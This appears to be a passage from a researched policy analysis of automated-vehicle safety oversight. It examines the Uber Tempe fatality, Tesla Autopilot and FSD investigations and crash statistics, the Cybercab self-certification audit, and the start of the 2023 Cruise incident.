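| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
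|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
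| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and a goal typical of the object's class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a few past positions, the software gave her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

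Neither prediction placed her in the Volvo's path. Simply plotting her positions, without classifying her, would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road.

Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet the company's operator training covered jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed track, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

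### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than the system allowed. The software then withheld braking for one second, a design Uber called action suppression.

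Uber told investigators that it delayed braking because it feared false alarms. A prototype that brakes hard for a hazard that does not exist can cause a crash, for instance with the car behind. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and calculate another path, and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

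Uber designed the software to brake hard after the pause only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. In Tempe the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 mph. She died at the scene.

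Removing the pause would not have prevented the crash. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once under this limit would still have left the car hitting her at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which on the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The software had lost far more time by failing to predict her path.

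Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies explained that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. In 17 of them its emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly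 before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

### The operator and automation complacency

With Volvo's systems off and Uber's own braking restricted, the operator was the main protection against a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit the woman on the next lap. The operator's last glance down lasted about five seconds and ended one second before the crash.

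The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less well, usually because it seldom fails. Researchers have found such complacency among air traffic controllers, in aviation crashes and in simulated industrial control rooms. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to monitor a more reliable system less closely. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times.

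This makes the middle period of development especially dangerous. An early prototype makes so many mistakes that its operator has to stay alert, and a finished car would need no operator. In between, the car drives well enough that its operator gets bored, but it still makes mistakes that can kill people.

The operator was watching television, and the NTSB described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate. But Uber already knew that operators were breaking its phone rule, so it needed a better safeguard than the rule itself. It had caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors checked the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible offence.

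### Uber's safety culture

Safety culture means the shared values and working habits that determine how an organisation handles risk. The NTSB judged Uber's inadequate and linked it to the operator's long distraction. The company's automated-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also acted as safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. Uber had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the crash. Using a phone while driving was a sacking offence, but Uber retrained and kept nine of the 18 offenders.

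Each test car at first carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It had installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and it told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The change increased Uber's exposure to risk and weakened its ability to learn from the tests. The operator responsible for preventing a crash now also had to look away from the road to record what the car had done wrong.

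Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also saw complacency in Uber's decision to drop the observer. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that Uber had done so because everything was going so well. On this view, managers, like operators, can mistake a run without serious accidents for proof that they need fewer precautions.

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's behaviour, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. Uber could not supply records showing when it had carried out phone checks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Safety learning therefore failed inside the company, before any question of sharing information with outsiders arose.

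Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles if each trip was a full lap, and its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company still had not designed its software to account for them, which fits poorly with the experience hypothesis.

Uber's earlier crashes gave less warning of the death in Tempe than their number suggests. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving autonomously. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. In two more, a pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. In the remaining two, one Uber car struck a bent bollard and another struck a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. None of the cars hit a pedestrian. A regulator who received all 37 reports might have asked why so many drivers were running into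 the back of Uber's cars, but would have found little about jaywalkers or inattentive operators.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Governor Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. The company commissioned an outside review, conducted an internal one, and resumed testing in December 2018 after a nine-month pause.

By then it had changed the software in several ways:

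- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed.
- It allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if this could only soften an impact.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's brake commands would take priority.

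Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of its software. The system identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. A company can tune its software to pass one known test, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations. But Uber was clearly able to fix the problems, including the radar conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's automatic braking.

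Uber also returned to putting two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It created a safety department separate from the development teams, hired experienced safety managers to run it, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

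Along with taking these precautions, Uber sharply reduced its road testing. Before the crash it had tested in Tempe, Scottsdale, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto at up to 45 mph. In late 2019 it was still limiting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Supporters of the experience hypothesis can fairly point out that Uber lost far more driving because of its weak precautions than it would have lost by applying for a permit.

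The investigation also made the lessons of Uber's failure public. Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of data, and any rival could read in the report how Uber's software had discarded the woman's past positions. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using any part of an NTSB report as evidence, which removes one reason for a company to withhold information. Arizona's order played no part in bringing these facts out.

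### The NTSB's recommendations and what followed

The NTSB made six recommendations in November 2019. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts review each application. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same application and review process. It asked Uber to finish building its safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) asked for responses within 90 days.

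NHTSA already invited companies to submit self-assessments but did not require them or publish any evaluation of them. Only 16 developers had filed one, whereas 62 held California's compulsory testing permit, and the self-assessments varied greatly in detail. Uber filed its own eight months after the crash. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, but the NTSB wanted the agency to examine safeguards before something went wrong.

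Arizona kept its approach after the crash. On 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash, Governor Ducey had issued a second executive order, partly to make clear that cars could drive without anyone behind the wheel. Companies running cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the vehicles met certain basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking it. Cars with an operator on board needed no statement, so Uber never filed one. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the second order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

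Tempe addressed a smaller problem, a decorative brick path in the median beside the crash site. The path looked like a place to walk, although signs next to it told pedestrians not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs.

Pennsylvania had no guidance for testing automated cars when Uber was driving them in Pittsburgh before the crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and officials told investigators that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, a company could apply for a permit by describing its operator training, its measures against fatigue and inattention, and its earlier testing away from public roads. To test above 25 mph, it needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a lone operator. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, including Uber.

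Uber told the NTSB that it expected to have its safety management system fully in place by 2024. It agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

### Whether a permit would have caught the faults

The NTSB listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department as a contributing factor, behind the operator's distraction and Uber's own failings. That claim is plausible but hard to test from one fatal crash.

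Other companies tested in Arizona under the same order. Randazzo (2018), in *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel*, named Waymo, General Motors and Intel, and noted that Waymo was already running cars with nobody at the wheel. None of them had killed a pedestrian in testing there, so permissive law did not make such a death inevitable, and Uber's own practices mattered.

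The clean records of three other companies make it somewhat more likely that they were safer than Uber, but they could also have been lucky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Uber's way of testing carried a one-in-five chance of a death over the period. If the other three had been just as careless and had driven as much, there would still have been a 51 percent chance that none of them killed anyone. If each had run only a one-in-twenty risk, that chance would have been 86 percent.

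Uber's record elsewhere raises the same difficulty. It also tested in Pittsburgh without state guidance and had no such death there. It had held a California permit for a year before the crash, but holding it did not lead Uber to correct the software, which was the same across its fleet of these Volvos. California required only one trained driver, so the permit did not stop Uber from moving to a single operator either. However, the permit covered only two cars, so California officials had little of Uber's testing to examine.

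It is more useful to ask which kind of permit might have revealed each fault. The following table compares the conditions California then set for testing with a driver against the expert review that the NTSB later recommended. The answers in the last column are judgments, because nobody reviewed Uber's plans in this way before the crash.

| Fault | California's permit | Expert review of a safety plan |
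|---|---|---|
| No safety department or safety plan | Unlikely to reveal it | Very likely, since the company would have to submit a plan |
| One operator, with video rarely reviewed | Required training and active monitoring, but no camera checks | Likely, since the plan must deal with inattention |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Unlikely to reveal it | Likely, if reviewers asked what would happen when the operator failed |
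| One-second pause before braking | Unlikely to reveal it | Possible, if reviewers asked how the car handled emergencies |
| Past positions discarded | Unlikely to reveal it | Unlikely without a detailed study of the software or a test with a jaywalking dummy |

California's limit of one penalty point for test drivers might have disqualified the Tempe operator, who had committed speeding offences in July 2015 and April 2016, depending on how the state counted offences from elsewhere. Uber's own standard allowed up to three minor violations in three years. But the NTSB did not consider her licensing or experience a factor in the crash, and a replacement with a clean record would have faced the same long, uneventful shifts with nobody checking the video.

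Even a thorough review would have relied on what Uber chose to describe. The company had a written ban on phones, a three-week training course and cameras in every car, all of which would have looked good in an application. Reviewers would have had to ask how often anyone watched the video, and then ask for the records. Pennsylvania officials asked all six applicants for more documents or clarification before granting a permit, which gives some reason to think that officials do ask such questions. However, the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer.

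A permit requirement in Arizona alone might also have moved the risk to other states. Uber had left San Francisco within a day of losing its registrations, and Pennsylvania had no permit scheme at the time. This was a reason for the NTSB to address its recommendations to NHTSA and the other states as well as to Arizona, since a company cannot avoid a national requirement by moving its cars to another state.

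## Tesla: driver assistance sold to the public without prior approval

Tesla sold its technology to ordinary drivers across the country and did not need to look for a lenient state, because NHTSA, the agency that could have set a national requirement, had not set one. In October 2015 the company released Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). California's testing permit did not cover Level 2 systems, which is why Uber had compared its own cars to Tesla's.

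### Self-certification in practice

Under self-certification, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and NHTSA can check them afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. But a carmaker has to certify only what a standard covers, and no federal standard covered software that steers a car. Tesla could therefore meet every standard without showing anyone how well Autopilot worked or how people used it.

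Many owners received Autopilot as a wireless software update to a car they already had. Tesla later released Full Self-Driving (FSD) the same way. FSD can also obey traffic signals and change lanes, but despite its name it is driver assistance, and the driver must supervise it at all times.

NHTSA published a policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, eleven months after Autopilot's release. The policy contained no performance guidance written for Level 2, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The agency could still seek recalls, including over misuse that a carmaker could have foreseen. In practice, someone had to show after the cars were sold that drivers were misusing Autopilot and that Tesla should have prevented it.

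### The Williston crash and the NTSB's request

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Neither Brown nor the car braked. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. In the manual, it told owners to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

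Two federal agencies investigated and reached different conclusions. NHTSA closed its case in January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. It also noted that Tesla had considered during development that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and judged the company's precautions adequate. Tesla had added one of these precautions in September 2016, four months after the crash, with an update that shut off Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver kept ignoring warnings.

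The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, but also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long. *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (Claims Journal, 2017) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver too much leeway.

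On 12 September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for and find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel, which the NTSB called a "poor surrogate" because driving is mainly a visual task and a person can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. Cadillac's 2018 system already used better technology, a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head.

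### Three more crashes

On 22 January 2018 a Model S on Autopilot ran into a parked fire truck on a freeway in Culver City, California. The car had been following another vehicle, which changed lanes to avoid the truck. The Tesla did not recognise the truck, so it sped up towards its set speed of 80 mph and hit the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and had never read the manual.

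The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes how long Tesla drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before the car warned them. At freeway speeds the first warning came after two minutes, or three if there was a car ahead. Between 8 and 25 mph it came after ten minutes. The car that crashed detected no hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but it gave no hands-off warning because its speed had dropped below 25 mph during that time.

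A United Nations regulation for Europe, due to take effect in early 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute. Under that rule, the Culver City driver would have had to touch the wheel or lose Autopilot well before the crash. He might still not have looked up, since he could have touched the wheel and gone on eating. But the limits Tesla chose were much looser than those the regulators set.

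Two months later, in March 2018, an Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, killed Walter Huang. Days earlier the system had steered towards the same area, and Huang had corrected it in time. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that he had told relatives this had happened there several times. In March 2019, almost three years after Williston, the same kind of crash killed one person in Delray Beach, Florida, when a Model 3 on a highway hit a truck's trailer. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* classed it as an intersection collision.

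By February 2020, Tesla had gone 882 days without formally answering the NTSB's recommendations (Duffy, 2020). The other five carmakers had replied, according to BloombergQuint. An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that most recipients answer within 90 days. Tesla had made its warnings more frequent and cut the ten-minute limit at low speeds to two minutes, but it still used the steering wheel to judge whether drivers were paying attention, the method the NTSB had objected to.

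### From investigation to recall

NHTSA opened a second Autopilot investigation in 2021, after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles. It examined 956 crashes and set aside about half, because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering and the car left the road. In 145, the car left a slippery road.

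At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved misuse. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and that this had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In 2017, with the same legal powers, it had reached the opposite conclusion about Tesla's safeguards. One difference was the evidence available. The agency had begun requiring crash reports in 2021, and 421 of the 467 crashes appeared in those reports or in news coverage.

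Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, though it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. This was six years and three months after the NTSB's recommendation and more than seven and a half years after the Williston crash. NHTSA's first investigation had covered 43,781 cars. The delay let the weakness spread to a fleet about 46 times as large, and the recall covered 2,031,220 cars.

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update that made the warnings more prominent. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached 98.8 percent of the cars by the end of 2025. That figure measures installation, not whether drivers paid more attention.

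There is reason to doubt that the remedy worked. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine the remedy. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. According to Quartz, the testing organisation Consumer Reports got no warning when it covered the camera inside an updated car and rested one hand on the wheel.

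The 20 crashes do not show whether the update helped, because the agency did not report how many miles updated cars had driven. The agency was still investigating in May 2026. In September, a congressman cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos do not show how often this happens, but they suggest that a determined or very tired driver can still defeat the checks.

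NHTSA also asked why Tesla had made related changes in updates outside the recall. A recall comes with a public description of the defect, which rivals and researchers can read, but a company that fixes a fault in a routine update can keep what it learned private.

### A regulator's figure built on Tesla's data

When NHTSA closed its first investigation in 2017, it reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40 percent less often after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering component. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the figure on Twitter the same day. The agency had calculated the figure from mileage and airbag data that Tesla supplied, and did not publish the data.

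Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, asked NHTSA for the data. NHTSA refused, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", and handed the data over only after a lawsuit, 641 days after the request. The firm's 2019 paper, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, reports that NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

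NHTSA's crash rates left out some of the miles the cars had driven. For example, if a car's odometer showed 2,000 miles at the last reading before Autosteer was installed and 10,000 at the first reading afterward, NHTSA counted the first 2,000 miles as "before" and everything past 10,000 as "after". It left out the 8,000 in between. Missing miles make a crash rate look higher than it was. Most of the missing miles were in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, so the error mainly inflated the earlier rate and created an apparent improvement.

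For the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars were only 13 percent of the total and may not have been typical. Both calculations also covered all driving after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. An insurance study that the firm cites found 13 percent fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled, but no significant effect on injury claims or on damage to other people's property. Still, the federal safety figure had been public for two years before outsiders could check it.

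### Tesla's published crash statistics

Tesla also publishes its own safety figures. Its executives said in 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and the company later changed its method and claimed it was about seven times safer. A Reuters investigation published in Carrier Management (2026) found that much of the claimed advantage came from the choice of comparison.

Tesla had counted only its crashes in which an airbag inflated, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which were too mild to set off an airbag. When a former NHTSA statistician counted only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the country as a whole, Tesla's tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Vehicle age explains some of the remaining gap. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average car in the U.S. was 12.8, and newer cars of every make have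 more safety equipment.

Road type also matters, because drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where there are far fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. The numbers below are invented and assume that assistance has no effect on safety.

| Invented example | Freeways | City streets | Overall crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, with or without assistance | 0.5 | 2.0 | |
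| Share of assisted miles | 90% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Share of all human-driven miles | 30% | 70% | 1.55 |

Assisted driving appears 2.4 times safer even though the system had no effect on crashes. If the system made crashes 50 percent more likely on both kinds of road, the overall assisted crash rate would be about 0.98, and assisted driving would still look 1.6 times safer. Only a comparison on similar roads can remove this error. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares this way.

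Drivers also choose when to switch the system off, and they tend to do so when traffic becomes difficult. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control ten seconds before the impact, Tesla's figure omits the crash. The federal window, however, can include crashes that the system did not cause. All of Tesla's choices described here make FSD look safer, but they do not show that it is more dangerous than a human driver. Tesla keeps private the data that could show whether it is.

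### Confidential reports and the senators' request

NHTSA officials can read details in Tesla's crash reports that are hidden from the public, including rivals and researchers. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly blacked out crash details as confidential business information.

Even NHTSA does not routinely get the mileage. In 2017 the NTSB asked it to make carmakers report the miles driven with these systems on, and almost nine years later the senators asked for the same thing. They also asked for the number of vehicles in use, the data behind public safety claims, and reports of dangerous events short of a crash, such as ignoring a school bus's stop sign, and whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims. The agency has described its reporting order as an early warning of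 defects, not a way to compare companies. That is a fair account of the order's purpose, but Tesla's figures are left without an official check. NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026).

Lawsuits have put some pressure on Tesla. In 2025 a jury returned a $243 million verdict against the company over an Autopilot crash in Florida that killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla has appealed. The sum is large for one crash, but it is only about 0.015 percent of Tesla's $1.6 trillion market value. Tesla has settled several similar cases without disclosing the terms. A settlement may still persuade a company to fix a fault, but it avoids a trial where outsiders could hear the evidence.

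### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, two-seat taxis without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal standards. The agency opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far the certification relied on Tesla's judgment that certain standards did not apply.

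Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead asked for an exemption and received it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to skip the exemption process "gobsmacking" (quoted in Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

Tesla argues that the rules on manual controls do not apply to a car that no human can drive. This resembles the third reading of the Geneva Convention, under which a requirement written for human drivers does not apply to automated driving. The argument makes some sense, because a brake pedal is useless in a car without a driver. But in June 2026 NHTSA had started removing the brake-pedal requirement for such vehicles, which suggests that it thought the requirement applied to them. NHTSA has said that the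 existing standards stay in force until it finishes.

The audit may settle whether Tesla could self-certify the car. It will not establish how safely the car drives, since NHTSA is still developing performance requirements for that, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026).

### Whether wide release sped up learning

Tesla defends its approach with a version of the experience hypothesis. It argues that customers drive far more than any test fleet could, so they meet rare situations sooner, and that it can send each improvement to all its customers. The company told Fortune (2019) that they had driven "billions of miles" on Autopilot. Uber's whole programme had covered a tiny fraction of that distance.

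Tesla does study what its cars record. Hundreds of workers in Utah label video from customers' cars and pass problems to engineers. Another group, informally called the "trauma team", reviews near misses with pedestrians. Few organisations have collected records of near misses on this scale, and Tesla could not have done so with a few hundred test cars.

Tesla did not need more miles, though, to learn that its driver monitoring was weak. The record of Brown's last trip already showed that a driver could keep his hands off the wheel for nearly all of 37 minutes. The NTSB recognized the weakness from that one crash, and other companies already had cameras that watched the driver. Tesla's billions of further miles mostly showed the same weakness again. Huang's near misses in Mountain View are a harder test of the company's argument, because a large fleet should provide this kind of warning,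 and the near misses did not lead to a correction in time.

The driving software's record is more mixed. Observers generally regard FSD as capable in many situations, and customers' video has probably helped. However, former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media. One began after a customer's video showed sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch blinding a camera. The former employees also said that the average distance between driver interventions fluctuated without steadily improving. Reuters spoke to nine former labellers and one former engineer but did not see the videos they described, and Tesla did not answer its questions.

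Before launching its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, Tesla spent months filming and labelling the streets there, although Musk had dismissed that method as slow and costly when Waymo used it. Nearly a year later the service had about 50 cars in the city, some with a human monitor on board. Waymo, which had only its own vehicles to learn from rather than millions of customers' cars, was running fully driverless taxis in 11 metropolitan areas. This comparison counts against the idea that the company with the most miles learns fastest, but it does not prove that customer data are of little use, because the two companies use different sensors and methods.

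Wide release also changed who took the risk. California required a test driver to have training and a good driving record, but Tesla's customers needed only an ordinary licence. Many had not read the manual, and the pedestrians and other drivers around them had not agreed to take part.

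## Cruise in 2023: what compulsory crash reports revealed

NHTSA's second Tesla investigation drew on crash reports that the agency began requiring in 2021. Before then, it had mostly invited companies to describe their own safety work. A serious test of the new requirement came in October 2023, when a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, badly injured a woman in San Francisco. Cruise reported the crash on time but omitted the most important fact.

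### Voluntary safety self-assessments

The Department of Transportation's guidance *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* encouraged developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 points. FenderBender's *DOT Praises Companies for Releasing AV Self-Evaluations* (2019) names 12 organisations that had done so by February 2019, including Waymo, GM and Uber. In August 2026, NHTSA's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26, excluding those it had removed because of broken links. By comparison, NHTSA expects 67 companies a year to report crashes of automated driving systems.

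Each company chose its own layout, presentation and wording, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*. Some published a general web page about safety, and others produced something closer to a printed brochure. The scheme was meant to let companies demonstrate that their technology was safe and to help the public accept it, which gave them little reason to dwell on their failures. Because the scheme was voluntary, NHTSA could not require crash counts or evidence that staff followed the documented procedures.

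The self-assessments put companies' promises in writing, so a journalist or an injured person's lawyer could later quote them. But the documents mostly described how a company planned to handle safety, and safety learning depends on knowing what went wrong.

### The Standing General Order of 2021

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. The agency needed no new law because an existing statute let it demand reports from anyone about possible vehicle defects. According to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*, the first list named 108 companies. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

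A company must report a crash if its system was in use in the 30 seconds beforehand. The original order covered crashes involving automated driving systems if they caused any injury or property damage, but covered those involving driver assistance only if they were more serious, such as crashes with a death, an inflated airbag or an injured pedestrian. The first report of a serious crash was due within a day, with updates after ten days and about a month. An unverified allegation, including one in a newspaper or a lawsuit, starts the reporting period, so a company cannot delay by saying that it is still investigating.

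NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with some details removed. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may request confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Rival engineers could learn most from the narrative, which Tesla regularly withheld along with other details.

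Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so nobody can turn the published counts into crash rates. The counts also depend on how well each company can detect its own crashes. Suppose carmaker A's vehicles have 100 reportable crashes and transmit data on all of them. Carmaker B's vehicles have 200, but B relies on customers' complaints and hears about only 60, so it reports fewer crashes than A despite having twice as many.

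NHTSA soon made small changes to the order. Its *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting* shows that the agency replaced the electronic form in August 2021 but left the duties unchanged. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), a second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023. It made some changes that the industry had wanted and put in writing several steps that NHTSA already required in practice. This version applied to Cruise.

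### The crash on 2 October 2023

Most of what the public knows about the crash's aftermath comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) made the report public. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing against a red light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph with her trapped underneath.

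Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, but accepted that its software had caused the dragging. The software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise, because of a mapping error, that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to pull over. This car stopped sooner only because it detected something interfering with a tyre.

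Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The mistake was moving without first locating the pedestrian.

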